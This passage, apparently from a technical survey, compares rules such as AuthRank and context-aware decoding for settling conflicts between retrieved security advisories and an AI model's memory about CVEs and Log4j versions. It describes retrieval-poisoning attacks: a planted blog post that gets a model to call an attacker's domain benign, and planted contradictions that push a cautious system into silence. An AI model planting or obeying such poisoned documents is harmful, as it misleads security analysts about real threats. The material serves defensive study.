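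Take an invented corpus of 300 documents. It contains an old advisory that recommends Log4j 2.15.0 and nine later posts that repeat the advice, each of which links only to the advisory. A document without incoming links scores $0.15/300=0.0005$. The old advisory scores

$$0.0005+0.85\times 9\times 0.0005\approx 0.0043$$

A correction published today starts with a score of 0.0005, less than an eighth of the old advisory's. The age penalty hardly helps, because in the test settings a document past a certain age loses only 1% of its original score per month. The old advisory would need over seven more years to fall to the correction's starting score, but Apache replaced its advice on Log4j 2.15.0 within days.

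The author bonus lifts a correction from Apache above posts by unknown writers, but it raises the score of Apache's old advisory by the same amount. If both reach the model, the instruction to prefer the higher score favours the outdated advisory. The correction could even raise the old advisory's score, because the prompt for inferring links specifies the highest rating when a later text "modifies" an earlier finding, as a correction does. Jia and colleagues expect texts that disagree to receive few links, but the prompt allows either outcome.

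They acknowledge the general problem. A first report from an author who is new to the corpus scores low for the same reason that a planted report does, and they didn't measure how often the system suppresses genuine new reports. The 10% to 15% gain suggests a lower $b$, but without that measurement it gives no information about $a$ for new documents.

An operator could reduce the problem by giving a revised advisory the score of the version it replaces. The program would have to confirm from the publisher's own site that the same publisher issued both. Otherwise, an attacker could get that score for a planted page by calling it a revision.

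### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | About the source | About the date | About the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | Nothing | Nothing | Token scores with and without the document |
| Tao and Agrawal's rule | Nothing | Nothing | The same, and the lead of the most likely token |
| DCRD | Nothing | Nothing | Token scores and attention weights |
| TruthfulRAG | Nothing | Nothing | Token probabilities with and without each chain of facts |
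| ProveRAG | A list of trusted pages | Nothing | Nothing |
| AuthRank | The author and the support from other documents | Publication date | Nothing |

None of these rules combines all three kinds of information. The first four measure the document's effect on the model, which can be the same for a true correction and a skilful forgery. They are most useful when the operator controls the corpus and mainly worries about wrong overrides.

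A model's confidence is a weak guide to whether it remembers a CVE record correctly. GPT-4o was confidently wrong about many names in *ClashEval*, and Gemma repeated its made-up story about VMware ESXi. A rule that favors confident memories over documents would also favor made-up answers like these, unless the developer had first checked how often the model's confident answers about CVEs are right.

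Information about the source remains useful when the model has no trained-in knowledge of a vulnerability, which is usually the case. It also lets a program check claims outside the text. Anyone can write that a notice comes from Apache, but a program can fetch Apache's page to verify it. A program can check dates the same way. AuthRank uses the publication date, but the date on which a newer version replaced the document is more informative.

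A system could use the model's confidence to decide how thoroughly to check an official record. It might accept the record without further checks when it agrees with the model's memory, and search for later revisions when the two disagree. If the model has no settled memory, the system would have to search every time. No one appears to have tested this approach on CVE records.

### When abstaining is the better answer

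Sometimes the evidence doesn't favour either side enough to act on. Let $p_d$ be the probability that the document is right and $p_m$ the probability that the memory is right. The two can add up to less than 1, because both may be wrong. If acting on a wrong answer costs $L$ and a further check costs $c$, and the check settles the matter, abstaining is better when

$$\max(p_d,p_m)<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

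Suppose a wrong version number leads to 20 hours of extra work and checking takes one hour. The assistant should answer without checking only if one of the values is at least 95% likely to be right. It could follow a document from a class in which 98% are right, but not one from a class in which only 80% are. For a server that anyone on the internet can reach, a wrong answer does far more harm, so the threshold is higher.

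This calculation doesn't detect attacks. If the assistant sets $p_d$ to the average of 98% for every document, it will follow a planted one too. Abstaining protects it only when something about the particular document, such as an unknown publisher, lowers $p_d$.

Jia and colleagues give an example of this in a second test. An attacker published a blog post claiming that a domain was harmless, then used the domain in an attack. No other document mentioned the domain. Without AuthRank, the model reported the domain as benign. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, and the model answered that it didn't know whether anyone had linked the domain to attackers. The second answer is better for analysts, as long as they don't read "unknown" as "safe".

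The same system would presumably give the same answer if the blog post were honest. Neither this test nor the one on hacking groups measured how often the model abstained on questions it could have answered. Models also differ in how readily they abstain. In *SECURE*, ChatGPT-4 abstained on questions about unseen CVEs ten times as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did. An attacker could exploit a very cautious system by planting contradictions until it stopped answering.

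If an assistant only says "I don't know", the administrator still has to resolve the conflict. Verification prompting worked better in the tests on security agents, because the agent marked the doubtful claim and continued with what it could check. Similarly, an assistant could report that a notice gives version 2.16.0, that its own knowledge suggests 2.17.1, and that the vendor's release page would settle the question.

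The assistant can often resolve a version conflict safely without deciding whether the document or the model's memory is correct. If both version numbers belong to real releases for the same Java version, installing the later one from the vendor's own site usually satisfies both claims. Conflicts about exposure have no such compromise, so if a protection blocks the attack according to the document but the model's memory suggests otherwise, the assistant should treat the server as vulnerable until someone has tested it.
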